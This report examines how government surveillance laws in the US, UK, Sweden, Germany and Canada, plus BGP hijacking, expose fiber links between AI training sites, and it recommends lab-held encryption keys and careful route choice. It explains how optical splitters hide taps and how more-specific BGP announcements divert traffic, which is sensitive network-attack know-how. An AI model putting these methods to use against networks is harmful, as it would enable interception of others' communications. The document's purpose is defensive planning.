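The law originally defined providers mainly as telecommunications carriers, companies offering communication or computing services, and other communication providers with access to the messages themselves. In April 2024, Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications, but excluded homes, hotels and other public accommodations, community facilities, and restaurants. Commentators believe Congress was responding to rulings that one unnamed company was not a provider, according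 to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The change was reportedly meant to reach data centers, though the government has never formally said so, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026).

The new wording could cover much of a training link. A company that rents out data center space, the owner of a regeneration building and the contractor who maintains the amplifiers all have access to the equipment it describes. It is less clear whether the wording covers a railway that only rents out the ground under a hut, since the railway may not be a "service provider" or have access to anything inside. Supporters of the change point out that a company must still be able to obtain the communications of foreigners abroad before it can receive a directive.

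This last condition and the rules on targets make Section 702 a weak basis for tapping a link between two American sites. The government could not target US persons, which rules out a lab incorporated in the United States, and it could not deliberately collect messages whose sender and recipients were all known to be in the country. A foreign company that rents American sites is more exposed, because the government could target its headquarters, which could exchange data with those sites. The government could also target a lab's foreign users, but it could demand their conversations from the lab or its cloud provider more easily than it could extract them from a fiber.

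### The repeal of Section 702

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, after two short extensions, under a repeal date Congress had written into the law. Surveillance continued because orders and directives already in force remain valid until their own expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reported that the surveillance court's latest opinion and order is dated March 17, 2026. An approval lasts at most a year, so Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives March 17, 2027 as the last day of collection. The order was still secret in early December, so the 2027 date is based on lawmakers' statements and the usual one-year term.

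A company that already has a directive cannot ignore it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government can still ask the surveillance court to enforce the directive, and the court can hold the company in contempt. The company can also challenge the directive in that court, and it keeps its protection from customers' lawsuits. In 2008, the court reached a similar conclusion about an earlier surveillance law that had expired.

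It is less clear whether the government can send a new directive to a company that had none on June 12. The transition rules preserve directives "issued" under the old law, but they also preserve the broader authorizations that directives are based on. The question could matter to a data center that opened after June.

Congress had not renewed Section 702 as of early December. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), Senator Mike Rounds describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress takes office. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants to act before then because he expects the next Congress to demand a very different law. Senator Ron Wyden told Sledge that he opposes a quick renewal without major reforms. On November 12, 27 groups asked congressional leaders to keep Section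 702 out of the defense bill, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026).

One bill from earlier this year would restore the old text unchanged, while another would require warrants for searches about Americans and narrow the definition of a provider. A lab signing a fiber contract for five years or more should assume that Section 702 may return in some form before the contract ends. If it does not, the government will generally need a separate Title I order for each target once the current authorizations expire.

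### Who would get the order, and who would know

Under most of these laws, a company that helps with a wiretap generally may not reveal it to the target or to a customer whose traffic shares the fiber. The table shows what this would probably mean for a lab.

| Who runs the link | Who would probably get the order | Who would know | What the lab would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, on dark fiber | Lab; or the fiber's owner, a hut landlord or a contractor, if the government wants to bypass the lab | A few people at the company that gets the order | The order itself, if the lab gets it; otherwise nothing, unless it notices the work |
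| Cloud provider | Cloud provider; possibly one of its carriers or landlords | The provider's legal team and the engineers who do the work | Probably nothing |
| Carrier, on managed fiber, wavelengths or IP transit | Carrier; possibly a landlord or contractor | Interception unit, plus any control-room or field staff it needs | Probably nothing |

The government would usually prefer to direct its order to the company that can help most easily. For an unencrypted wavelength, that is the carrier. If the customer holds the encryption keys, an order for the content would have to go to the lab or the operator of its sites. Holding its own keys protects a lab less if it rents its computers, because the cloud provider may be able to reach the data before it is encrypted. The government might then order the provider to copy the data inside the building instead of intercepting it on the link.

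Even an order addressed to the lab may reach only one lawyer and a couple of engineers, who cannot tell their colleagues about it. The lab should decide in advance who receives such orders and who checks them. Otherwise, an order may go to a site manager who does not know what the law requires.

The lab may never learn of an interception elsewhere on the link. Under the Wiretap Act, the people named in an order normally receive notice within 90 days after the surveillance ends, though a judge can postpone it. A lab not named in the order may receive none. Under FISA, the government generally gives notice only if it plans to use the evidence in a legal proceeding.

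A contract cannot override these rules, but it can require the carrier to check that each order is valid, limit its help to what the order demands, and tell the lab as soon as the law allows. The buyer can also ask whether the carrier has equipment that can copy this circuit, and where. The carrier has more freedom to answer that question because it concerns the network's design rather than any particular order. The buyer should give little weight to a carrier's statement that it has received no orders, because a carrier under a secrecy order may have to avoid the question and the salesperson may not know.

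### AT&T's splitter room

Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, exposed the best-known case of hidden cooperation. In a sworn statement in 2006, he described equipment that AT&T had installed in 2003 at 611 Folsom Street in San Francisco. Optical splitters divided the light on fibers connecting AT&T's internet backbone with other networks, so that one copy of the traffic continued to its destination and the other went to Room 641A, which AT&T's ordinary technicians could not enter. Klein said the NSA had cleared the employee who worked there.

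Klein's job included connecting circuits to the splitters. While troubleshooting one, he learned from another technician that AT&T was installing similar equipment in Seattle, San Jose, Los Angeles and San Diego. He knew the cabling firsthand and had AT&T documents that described it, but he could not see what happened to the traffic after it entered the room.

Customers had no practical way to detect the copying. Splitting a signal into two equal parts weakens each by about 3 decibels, which is easy to measure, but only AT&T could measure light levels inside its building. Routers on either side of the split generated a new signal, so the customer's equipment would have shown nothing unusual.

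The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of customers in January 2006. In 2008, Congress gave legal immunity to companies that had helped with the warrantless surveillance program President George W. Bush authorized after the September 11 attacks. A judge dismissed the customers' case in 2009 without deciding whether the surveillance had been legal. The customers, who had not been warned at the time, therefore received no compensation.

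Klein described splitters on links between internet networks, which would carry a lab's traffic if the lab used IP transit, so his account is not evidence that AT&T copied private circuits. It does show that a carrier's field staff can build a tap without knowing its purpose, and that a carrier can keep a tap secret from customers for years.

### The arguments over Section 702

Officials defend Section 702 mainly by pointing to its results. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on information collected under it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. The Trump administration has also credited Section 702 with helping to stop a 2024 attack on a Taylor Swift concert. Support has come from both parties. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, said, "We couldn’t go without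 702 for that six months," according to a June statement from the Senate Republican Leader (2026).

George Barnes, a former deputy director of the NSA, told CyberScoop that Section 702 had been especially useful against foreign hackers. This matters to AI labs because the same power that might expose some of their traffic could also help the government discover a foreign attack on a carrier. Barnes did not say enough to show how often this happens, and the government keeps most of the evidence secret.

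Much of the criticism concerns the FBI's ability to search the collected data for information about Americans without a warrant. The official count of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Former NSA general counsel Glenn Gerstell credits the 2024 reforms with a dramatic improvement. Goitein replies that the FBI failed to count searches made with one of its tools, so the real number is unknown. Officials oppose a warrant requirement, saying it would slow urgent investigations.

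For a company that owns or maintains part of a training link, the broad definition of a provider matters more than the dispute over searches. Goitein argues that the government can now demand help from a "dizzying range" of American companies. The Biden administration promised to use the 2024 change only for the kind of business that had prompted it, but CyberScoop reports that the Trump administration has made no such promise. Warner tried and failed to write a narrower definition into law. There is little public evidence of how either administration has used the provision, so it is hard to tell whether the critics' fears have come true.

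Critics have the stronger argument on this point. If the government needed only data centers, Congress could have named them. A secret or voluntary limit also gives a small contractor no firm basis for refusing a directive. The case for Section 702 as a whole is harder for outsiders to judge, because the successes and many of the abuses are classified.

### Collection outside the United States

FISA does not cover most surveillance abroad unless it intentionally targets US persons. American agencies conduct such surveillance mainly under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended. They do not need a court order to collect a foreign target's communications, even those with Americans. The executive order does not let them compel companies to help, so they rely on voluntary cooperation, foreign partners or covert access.

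The NSA's tapping of Google's and Yahoo's private links is the closest known precedent for tapping links between training sites. The Washington Post reported that the NSA collected the data outside the United States, with British help and secret access provided by an unnamed telecommunications company. Google and Yahoo could have reviewed every American order they received without learning of the tapping. Both companies expanded encryption between their data centers.

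The June repeal also weakened the protection of Americans abroad by removing other sections of the same law, which had required the government to get a court order to target a US person outside the country. Once existing orders expire, the main safeguard appears to be a rule in Executive Order 12333 that requires the attorney general to find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Shortly before the repeal, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft another executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap in surveillance powers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

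The example link has both ends in the United States, so collection abroad is a concern mainly if some of its traffic leaves the country. A backup path through Canada could expose the traffic to such collection, even if the lab uses it for only a few hours after a cable cut, and would also bring the traffic under Canadian law.

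## Choosing a route that crosses foreign countries

A country has some power over a link if it can order someone to open, copy or cut it, even if only the backup path runs through that country. The United Kingdom, Sweden and Germany can collect traffic that only passes through them. Canada is close to passing a law that would require some carriers to prepare for interception. If a lab holds its own encryption keys, a transit country gets only ciphertext and the timing of the traffic, so a separate second path across a border is usually better than a domestic one that shares a trench with the first. Putting a training site abroad exposes the lab much more, because it decrypts its data there.

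### How a link comes under foreign law

A training site abroad gives the local government the most power. The government can order the staff to cooperate, and police with a warrant can take the machines that hold the weights.

A submarine cable comes ashore at a landing station, a building that powers the cable and connects it to the land network. The country where it lands can regulate the station and the part of the cable within its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast. A country has much less authority over a cable that passes farther out and never lands there, and there may be no local company it can give orders to.

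A country's authorities can attach a receiver to the fiber at an amplifier hut. A control room can expose a link to the authorities even in a country that no fiber enters, because its engineers hold the passwords to equipment elsewhere. A carrier that hands its night shift to a control room in another country may therefore bring the link under that country's law.

The carrier's owners and subsidiaries can also create legal exposure. *Bill C-22* (Song and Graham, 2026) describes an Ontario case about OVH, a French cloud company with data centers in Canada. In 2025, the Ontario Court of Justice upheld an order for data on servers in France, the United Kingdom and Australia. It found that the French parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada and that its Canadian subsidiary had access to the data. The case is under appeal, and it concerned stored data rather than a fiber. If the reasoning survives,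 a court in any country where a carrier does business might be able to obtain the carrier's records about a link.

Finally, a backup path may cross a border even when both sites are in the same country. Some protected circuits send the same light down both paths all the time so that the receiver can switch within milliseconds, which means a foreign backup always carries a full copy of the traffic. Other circuits use the backup only after a failure. The buyer should ask which kind the carrier is offering.

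### Four countries compared

No court appears to have applied any of these laws to a link between AI training sites, so the answers about private fiber are interpretations of the statutes.

| | United Kingdom | Sweden | Germany | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is mere transit enough? | Yes, for bulk interception | Yes, if an operator's cable carries the signal over the border | Yes, for foreign intelligence | Yes for a court-ordered wiretap, but carriers have no duty to prepare fiber for one yet |
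| Does the duty reach the owner of a private fiber? | Probably | Probably not, unless the owner also provides a public network | Probably not, if the owner carries only its own traffic | Unsettled under Bill C-22; a judge can already order a person to assist |
| Can the state require removal of encryption? | Yes, if the operator applied it | The cable duty does not cover a customer's encryption | Probably the carrier's own, but not a customer's | Under Bill C-22, only if the carrier supplied it and has the keys |
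| May the carrier tell the customer? | Not without permission | No | Generally not | Under Bill C-22, often only with the minister's permission |

### The United Kingdom

A bulk interception warrant lets a British intelligence agency collect large volumes of communications from a cable without naming each target in advance. Its main purpose must be to obtain communications that people outside the British Islands send or receive, or data about those communications. A minister issues the warrant for six months at a time, and a Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve it.

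Traffic between two foreign sites can therefore qualify just because its cable lands in Cornwall. Arguing that gradients do not count, because machines exchange them and the law refers to "individuals", would probably not keep a lab's traffic out of the collection. A warrant also allows the agency to take other communications if it must do so to get the ones it wants.

Technical capability notices require companies to be ready for such warrants. Under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the minister must consider a notice necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve it. A notice can require a company to provide facilities, change its equipment or remove encryption "applied by or on behalf of that operator". The minister can also send a notice to a company outside the United Kingdom, requiring it to act there. An amendment lets the minister send a notice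 to one company to make another able to help, so a firm that supplies the carrier might receive one.

The 2024 amendments broadened these powers. An operator that asks for a review of a notice must not make changes during the review that would reduce its ability to help. The government can also require some operators to report changes to their services in advance. A carrier under such a requirement might have to tell the government before offering customers stronger encryption.

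Section 255 of the Act, *Further provision about notices under section 252 or 253*, requires the minister to consult a company before giving it a notice, and forbids the company to reveal the notice to anyone without the minister's permission. In February 2025, the Washington Post reported that the government had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. The government would not confirm the order, and customers learned of it only through the press.

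Under the Home Office's code of practice, companies with fewer than 10,000 customers do not have to maintain a permanent interception capability, but they may still have to help with a particular warrant.

### Sweden

Chapter 9, section 30 of Sweden's Electronic Communications Act requires operators that own a cable crossing the Swedish border to deliver the signals in it to collection points, known as *samverkanspunkter*. This duty applies at all times and to all the signals, whether or not anyone suspects the customer of anything.

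A special court decides which fibers Sweden's signals intelligence agency, FRA, may collect from and what kinds of search terms it may use, for up to six months at a time. A separate inspection authority then gives FRA access only to those fibers. FRA may not keep communications whose sender and recipient are both in Sweden. This rule does not protect transit traffic, so data going from Finland to Norway through Sweden is as open to collection as data going from Finland to Stockholm.

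It is less clear how the duty applies to dark fiber. The act's definition of a network, published in the official statute book, Svensk författningssamling (2022), includes passive parts and optical transmission, whatever information they carry. Unlit fiber is therefore part of a network. But the duty falls on an "operator", which in this act means a company that provides a public network or related facilities.

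A lab that leases strands from a carrier can still be tapped through the carrier, which owns the cable. The carrier has no equipment in the lab's light path, so it would have to splice in a splitter to deliver a copy of the signal. A buyer should ask how the carrier does this for other dark fiber customers. If a splitter is already in place when the lab first measures the fiber, the light it diverts will look like ordinary loss.

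Sweden also has ordinary court-ordered wiretaps. According to Telenor (2017), a carrier that operates in Sweden, the previous act required operators to build their networks so that they could carry out interception without revealing it. The current act imposes a similar duty and also requires secrecy about signals intelligence. A carrier that delivers signals to a collection point does not have to break encryption that its customer applied.

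### Germany

German surveillance law is currently changing. The Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), the foreign intelligence service, long intercepted communications between foreigners. Until 2016, its only legal basis for doing so was a general clause describing its tasks, according to a government bill published by the Bundestag, the German parliament.

In May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the constitution's protection of private communications also covers foreigners abroad. It allowed the BND, the foreign intelligence service, to continue strategic surveillance, in which it searches large volumes of traffic without suspecting a particular person, but required limits and independent oversight. The revised BND Act, which took effect in 2022, created an Independent Control Council and capped collection at 30 percent of existing telecommunications networks, which is too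 high a cap to protect any particular link.

The revised act covers communications between foreigners outside Germany, so it applies even to traffic that only passes through the country. Telecommunications providers, and companies that help supply their services, must assist when ordered to. DE-CIX, which runs a large exchange point in Frankfurt where networks pass traffic to one another, challenged orders to copy traffic for the BND, but the Federal Administrative Court rejected its claim in 2018. DE-CIX had to comply even though it had no relationship with most of the people whose messages crossed its switches.

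A separate law governs traffic between Germany and other countries. Germany's constitutional court (BVerfG) found in *Strategische Inland-Ausland-Fernmeldeüberwachung durch den BND im Bereich der Cybergefahren teilweise verfassungswidrig* (2024) that the power to search that traffic for cyber threats was partly unconstitutional, but let it continue until December 31, 2026 at the latest.

The Bundestag adopted a broad reform of German intelligence law on November 13, 2026 (Hausding, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*, 2026). Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, called it the largest in the country's history. The reform allows active measures such as shutting down the servers of state hacking groups, and gives the Independent Control Council a larger role. beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) adds that the services will be able to block data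 streams. If they blocked a training link by mistake, the outage would look like a cable cut.

Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, welcomed a rule in the draft that makes the requesting service, not the provider, responsible for checking that a request is lawful. This spares carriers legal work, but it means a customer cannot count on its carrier to catch an unlawful request. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026), a civil rights group, devoted part of its opinion on the draft to secret access to telecommunications providers' computer systems. A provider cannot warn a customer about access it does not know of. Parliament may have changed either rule before the vote, so a buyer should check the final text and when each part takes effect.

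For ordinary wiretaps, German technical rules require a carrier to remove protection it applied inside its own network, but not to decrypt what a customer encrypted beforehand. Carriers generally may not tell customers about an intelligence order.

### Canada

Canada currently requires less of fiber carriers than the other three countries do. The Government of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2026) describes a 1995 license condition that covers only voice telephony, and calls help from other services "entirely voluntary". Song and Graham write that only mobile carriers have to keep an interception capability, and that the police rely on informal arrangements with the rest. Help is not always voluntary, though. Under the Criminal Code, a judge who authorizes a wiretap can order a person to assist, so a carrier with no interception system in place may still have to let the police attach a receiver.

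Bill C-22 would change this. The House of Commons passed it on June 18, 2026, and the Senate passed an amended version on December 3 by 58 votes to 6, according to *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026). The bill has gone back to the House and is not yet law.

The bill would require selected companies to be able to carry out existing orders, but it does not create new powers to intercept. Regulations would designate some classes of company as "core providers", and the Government of Canada expects traditional telecommunications companies to be among them. The public safety minister could also give confidential orders to individual providers, with the approval of the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent official.

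A House committee amended *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (SECU Committee, 2026) so that, as under CALEA, a provider would have to decrypt a customer's data only if it had supplied the encryption and could undo it. The committee also excused providers from any requirement that would create a "systemic vulnerability", roughly a weakness that could expose the data of people not under investigation. It limited ministerial orders to two years. Providers could ask the minister for permission to disclose an order.

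In the Senate, Yuen Pau Woo proposed going further, so that the new act could never force a provider to decrypt anything or weaken its encryption. The Senate rejected this by 49 votes to 13. According to Geist, a law professor and critic of the bill, Senator Tony Dean called the change both unnecessary and harmful to investigations. Another senator objected that it could not be both.

The vote changed little for a lab that holds its own keys, because the committee's limit already covers encryption that a customer applies. Woo's amendment would have helped customers who buy encryption from the carrier. Those customers would do better to hold their own keys than to wait for another amendment.

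In Geist's view, the Senate's most important change would require the government to be satisfied that each obligation is necessary and proportionate. The government opposed this change, so the House may remove it.

The *Lawful Access Act, 2026* (Parliament of Canada, 2026) also describes a procedure for enforcing foreign orders for transmission data or subscriber information held in Canada. A third country might use it to get a Canadian carrier's records of when a link was busy, but not the data the link carried.

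### If the lab owns the fiber

Within the United States, owning or controlling more of a link generally gives the lab more protection. Abroad, it can reduce that protection, because the lab becomes an operator with its own duties instead of a carrier's customer.

The United Kingdom is the clearest example. Under the definitions in *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the Act, a company is a telecommunications operator if it controls a telecommunication system that is partly in the country, or controls one from there, even if it has no customers. A lab that owns strands and amplifiers on a British stretch of a route between two other countries is therefore probably an operator. It has also applied the encryption itself, and a technical capability notice can require an operator to remove encryption it has applied. If the lab instead rents a wavelength on the same cable and encrypts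 at its own sites, the carrier is the operator and has not applied the encryption.

A lab with a training site in the United Kingdom gains little from this distinction. It controls the switches and encryptors in its own building, so it may be an operator no matter who owns the fiber outside.

In Sweden, a lab that owns a cable and carries only its own traffic probably falls outside the delivery duty. The duty could apply if the lab sold spare strands to other companies, as many cable owners do to recover costs. German law similarly covers companies that provide telecommunications to others. It is unclear whether a subsidiary that carries traffic for its parent company counts as such a provider, so a lab should settle this before it puts the fiber in a local subsidiary's name.

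Bill C-22's limit on decryption protects information encrypted by someone "to whom the electronic service provider provides services". A lab that carries its own data has no such customer. If Canada treated the lab as a provider, which is doubtful, the lab could not rely on that limit and would have to argue that decryption created a systemic vulnerability.

One advantage of owning the link is that the lab knows about any order it receives and can send its own lawyers to contest it, whereas a carrier's customer will probably never hear of an order served on the carrier. But if the link only crosses a country, it is usually better to buy service from a carrier and keep the keys and the people who manage them outside that country. The government there could still send a demand to the lab directly, but it would have less to seize if the lab refused.

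### What the Strasbourg court required

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the British and Swedish systems on May 25, 2021. Its rulings bind most European countries, including the United Kingdom, Sweden and Germany, but not Canada or the United States.

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the judges accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but they required "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the government must approve the operation at the start, the agency must assess at each stage whether its actions are necessary and proportionate, and someone independent must supervise the work and review it afterward. The safeguards matter more as the agency moves from collecting communications to searching them and then to having analysts read the results.

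The older British law failed in three ways. A minister approved warrants without independent authorization, applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and analysts could use terms linked to a particular person without prior internal approval. The 2016 Act had already replaced that law and introduced the Judicial Commissioners.

Sweden came closer to meeting the required standard in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, because a court already approved FRA's operations. The judges still found three faults: Sweden did not require FRA to consider people's privacy before sharing material with foreign partners, lacked an effective review after the fact, and had no clear rule for destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data.

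The last fault matters most to an AI lab. Model weights and gradients are mostly not personal data, so a rule that protects only personal data would let an agency keep them indefinitely. An organization brought the complaint, and the judges were concerned about organizations' correspondence as well as individuals'.

Even so, the rulings protect a lab only modestly. They regulate bulk interception instead of ending it, and they were written with private correspondence in mind. A later ruling, *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), lets people outside the UK complain about interception that happened there, which should help foreign companies too. But the final ruling on the Swedish complaint, filed in 2008, took almost 13 years, and a model would be obsolete long before then.

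### United States export and cable rules

American law can apply to traffic outside the United States. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that required a license to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would repeal the rule and not enforce it. Export policy on AI has changed often since, so the lab's lawyers should confirm whether any control on weights applies on the day the link opens. Older restrictions, such as those on embargoed countries and on military users in China, can apply regardless of a model's size.

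The abandoned threshold is still useful for planning because a new rule might use a similar one. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. A trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters on every token would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

Encrypted transfers get special treatment under 15 CFR 734.18, a section of the export regulations. Sending unclassified technology or software does not count as an export if it meets these conditions:

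- It stays encrypted from the sender, or the sender's security boundary within one country, to the recipient or the recipient's equivalent boundary.
- No third party receives the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption modules comply with FIPS 140-2 or its successors, with key management that follows US government guidance, or the protection is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo.

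Customer-held keys fit these conditions well. A carrier that generates the keys is a third party with the means to decrypt, so encryption bought from the carrier may not qualify. This gives a lab a legal reason, as well as security reasons, to hold its own keys.

The exemption is most useful when data only passes through another country. If a site in Sweden decrypts the weights, the lab should treat them as having reached Sweden and check whether sending them there requires a license. A separate rule covers handing over keys or passwords knowing that someone will use them to get controlled technology.

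In August 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules specifically for submarine cables that land in the United States. By default, the FCC will refuse a cable license to a company controlled by a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia. The rules also restrict new leases of capacity to such companies and the use of equipment on the FCC's list of security risks. Applicants must certify that they have a plan for managing cybersecurity and physical risks.

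A lab that buys a wavelength on a licensed cable does not normally need a license of its own. A company generally has to apply for one if it owns the American landing station or at least 5% of the cable. The FCC also proposed licensing the owners of the terminal equipment that lights individual strands. If it adopts that proposal, a lab that buys a submarine fiber pair and lights it with its own equipment could come under the rules without owning any of the cable. None of this applies to a fiber that crosses the Canadian border on land, though a cable laid under one of the Great Lakes may need a license.

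### A backup path through Ontario

Suppose the example link runs from Detroit to Buffalo along the south shore of Lake Erie, through Toledo and Cleveland, and the carrier offers a backup through southern Ontario. By road, the Canadian route is about 410 km and the U.S. route about 590 km. With huts 80 km apart, the Canadian stretch would have about five.

The obvious alternative is a second path south of the lake. It would add 180 km of fiber, two or three huts and 0.9 milliseconds of delay in each direction compared with the Ontario path. The delay hardly matters if the sites exchange each update in one stream. A bigger concern is that the southern backup may share a trench with the main path for part of the way, because railways and highways run close together along the same shore.

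If the main path fails twice a year for 12 hours each time, an idle Ontario backup would carry the traffic for 24 hours a year, or 0.3% of the time. Limiting unencrypted traffic to those 24 hours would not help much, because at 20 Tb/s a full copy of a trillion-parameter model can cross in 0.8 seconds.

If the lab holds the encryption keys, the Ontario path is the better choice unless the carrier can show that a southern one is physically separate. Under a Canadian order, the carrier could hand over only ciphertext, and the transfer should not count as an export. If Bill C-22 becomes law, the carrier may have to install equipment that can copy the circuit's traffic, and the lab may not learn of it. Intruders could target that equipment, but it would not hold the keys.

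If the carrier runs the encryption, the risks of the backup outweigh its benefits, because the carrier might have to decrypt the traffic under Bill C-22 and the export exemption might not apply. The lab should then either move the keys to its own sites before it accepts the backup or stay south of the lake.

A lab that uses DiLoCo has a third option, going without a backup. The downtime assumed here is well below the 2% that did little harm in Reddy's small simulations, but the lab should first test how its own training run handles a 12-hour separation.

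### From Sweden to the United Kingdom

The second choice is between two routes from a training site in Sweden to one in the United Kingdom. One goes overland into Norway and then by submarine cable to the north of England. The other goes south into Germany and then west.

Neither route avoids the strongest laws involved, because those are the laws of the countries at the two ends. An operator that owns the cable out of Sweden has to deliver its signals to the collection points, whichever border the cable crosses. In Britain, a bulk warrant can cover the cable where it lands, and the lab may receive a technical capability notice because it controls equipment there. A lab that cannot accept a British order to remove its encryption should put the second site in another country, since no choice of route can prevent such an order.

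Both transit countries allow surveillance of foreign traffic. Norway's Intelligence Service Act of 2020 lets the country's military intelligence service make providers copy traffic that crosses the border, but a court must approve searches of the stored data. Germany allows strategic surveillance of foreign traffic, and its rules are about to change. In both countries, if the lab encrypts its traffic at its own sites, the carrier has no readable data.

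It is better to choose by the number of countries each route crosses. The Norwegian route can cross the North Sea directly, so it adds only one country. A route through Germany may also enter Denmark on the way south and the Netherlands before crossing to England. Even a short stretch through a country can expose traffic to spying. In 2021, the Danish broadcaster DR reported that the NSA had used Denmark's access to internet cables to spy on politicians in Sweden, Norway, Germany and France. The spying depended on cooperation between two intelligence services, and a customer would not have learned about it by reading Danish law.

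The Norwegian route is therefore the better main path if the price and delay are similar. The German one is still a good backup because it uses different land routes and a different sea crossing. A carrier might instead offer two paths through Norway, which would keep the number of countries down. But if both used the same submarine cable, one ship's anchor could cut them both and stop the training run, and repairs at sea commonly take weeks because a ship has to reach the break and lift the cable. In that case, the lab should prefer the German backup, even though it involves more governments.

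### Whether to avoid borders

The main reason to keep a route within one country is that a lab signing a fiber contract today cannot know what a transit country will demand from its carriers in 2035. The contract may last 15 years or more, and the German and Canadian votes came less than three weeks apart. The lab would probably not hear about an order in a transit country, and it would need foreign lawyers to contest one. An American lab has another reason to keep traffic at home, because US agencies need no court order for much of the collection they do abroad under Executive Order 12333.

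Advocates of avoiding borders can also point out that in each additional country a route crosses, another agency could record the ciphertext and try to decrypt it later.

The argument against requiring a domestic route is that most failures and attacks have little to do with borders. Excavators cut domestic cables, and Salt Typhoon broke into American carriers inside the United States. A state willing to tap a cable secretly can do so outside its own territory. Customer-held encryption keys protect the content in all of these cases, while a domestic route protects it only against foreign governments that act through their own laws. Requiring a domestic route can also leave the lab with two paths in the same trench.

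The reply is stronger for most labs, as long as they actually hold their own keys. A lab has no reason to accept a foreign path when a domestic one is equally separate and costs about the same. But if the domestic path is clearly worse, the lab should use the foreign one and spend its effort on the encryptors.

A lab that expects a top-priority operation by a leading state has to reason differently, because it cannot be sure that its encryptors will withstand the attack. A foreign stretch gives a capable government another place to work on the cable undisturbed. But such a lab would gain little from rerouting the cable domestically, because the draft SL5 standard forbids any direct network link between enclaves that hold weights, even a short domestic one.

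## Protecting links over routed networks from BGP hijacking

If a lab's traffic crosses the public internet, a false BGP announcement can divert it, even if the lab chose its carriers and countries carefully. In August 2026, an attacker diverted a software company's traffic this way, obtained a valid security certificate in the company's name and sent some of its customers a malicious update. The same attack on a well-built tunnel between training sites would not expose the tunnel's contents, but it could still cut the connection for hours.

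### Which links are exposed

A training operation may depend on publicly announced addresses, and so be open to hijacking, in several places:

- An encrypted tunnel over IP transit, which a lab might use for its regular exchange if it trains with DiLoCo.
- An internet backup for a private link. It carries traffic only after the main link fails, but someone who can cut the fiber can choose when that happens.
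- Services that support the link, such as remote management, software updates for the encryptors, and the servers that issue or revoke certificates. A lab with its own dark fiber may still reach these over the internet.

Dark fiber and wavelengths have no public route to hijack, because no equipment along the way looks up an address. The lab may run BGP between its own routers at the two ends, but no outside network takes part, so an outsider's announcement cannot reach them. A cloud provider's backbone offers similar protection as long as the traffic stays on it.

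### How a false route wins

An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number. Networks announce addresses in blocks, and the number after the slash in a block's name is how many leading bits its addresses share. The block 162.55.0.0/16 contains the 65,536 addresses that start with 162.55. The block 162.55.80.0/24 contains 256 of those addresses.

Each independent network on the internet is called an autonomous system (AS) and has a number. Hetzner, a German hosting company, is AS24940. When it announces a block of IP addresses, each network that passes the announcement on adds its own number to the front. A distant router therefore receives a path, a list of the networks the route supposedly crosses, ending with the one that first announced the block. BGP does not check that the list is true.

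If a router knows several routes to an address, it uses the one for the smallest address block, and it compares paths only when the blocks are the same size. Anyone who announces a /24 inside another network's /16 therefore gets the traffic for those 256 addresses from every network that accepts the announcement. Most networks refuse announcements for blocks smaller than a /24, so a hijacker usually can't use them.

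In 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a more specific route for the site's addresses. Its upstream provider passed the route on, and YouTube's traffic from around the world went to Pakistan for about two hours, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026).

The same rule can divert traffic from a lab's private fiber. Suppose a router at one site has a private route to the other site's /16 and also an internet connection. If it receives a false route over the internet for a /24 within that /16, it will send traffic for those addresses to the internet instead of over the fiber. The lab can prevent this by giving training traffic its own routing table with no internet routes. Its routers should also reject any announcement of the lab's own addresses that comes from outside its network.

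### The August 2026 hijack

Softaculous, which makes software for web hosting companies, rented servers from Hetzner. The servers' addresses were in 162.55.80.0/24, but Hetzner announced only the /16 that contains it. Softaculous published an account of the attack, *Security Incident* (2026), under the name of Virtualizor, the product that the attacker targeted. Madory's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* (2026), written for the monitoring company Kentik, analyzes the routes. Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* (2026) adds details about the certificate and the networks involved.

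| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 28, 20:57 | The false route for the /24 appears |
| August 28, 21:30 | The attacker's certificate appears in public logs |
| August 29, 08:44 | Hetzner announces the /24 itself, and the diversion stops within minutes |
| August 29, about 14:10 | Hetzner withdraws its /24 |
| August 29, 19:55 | The false route returns |
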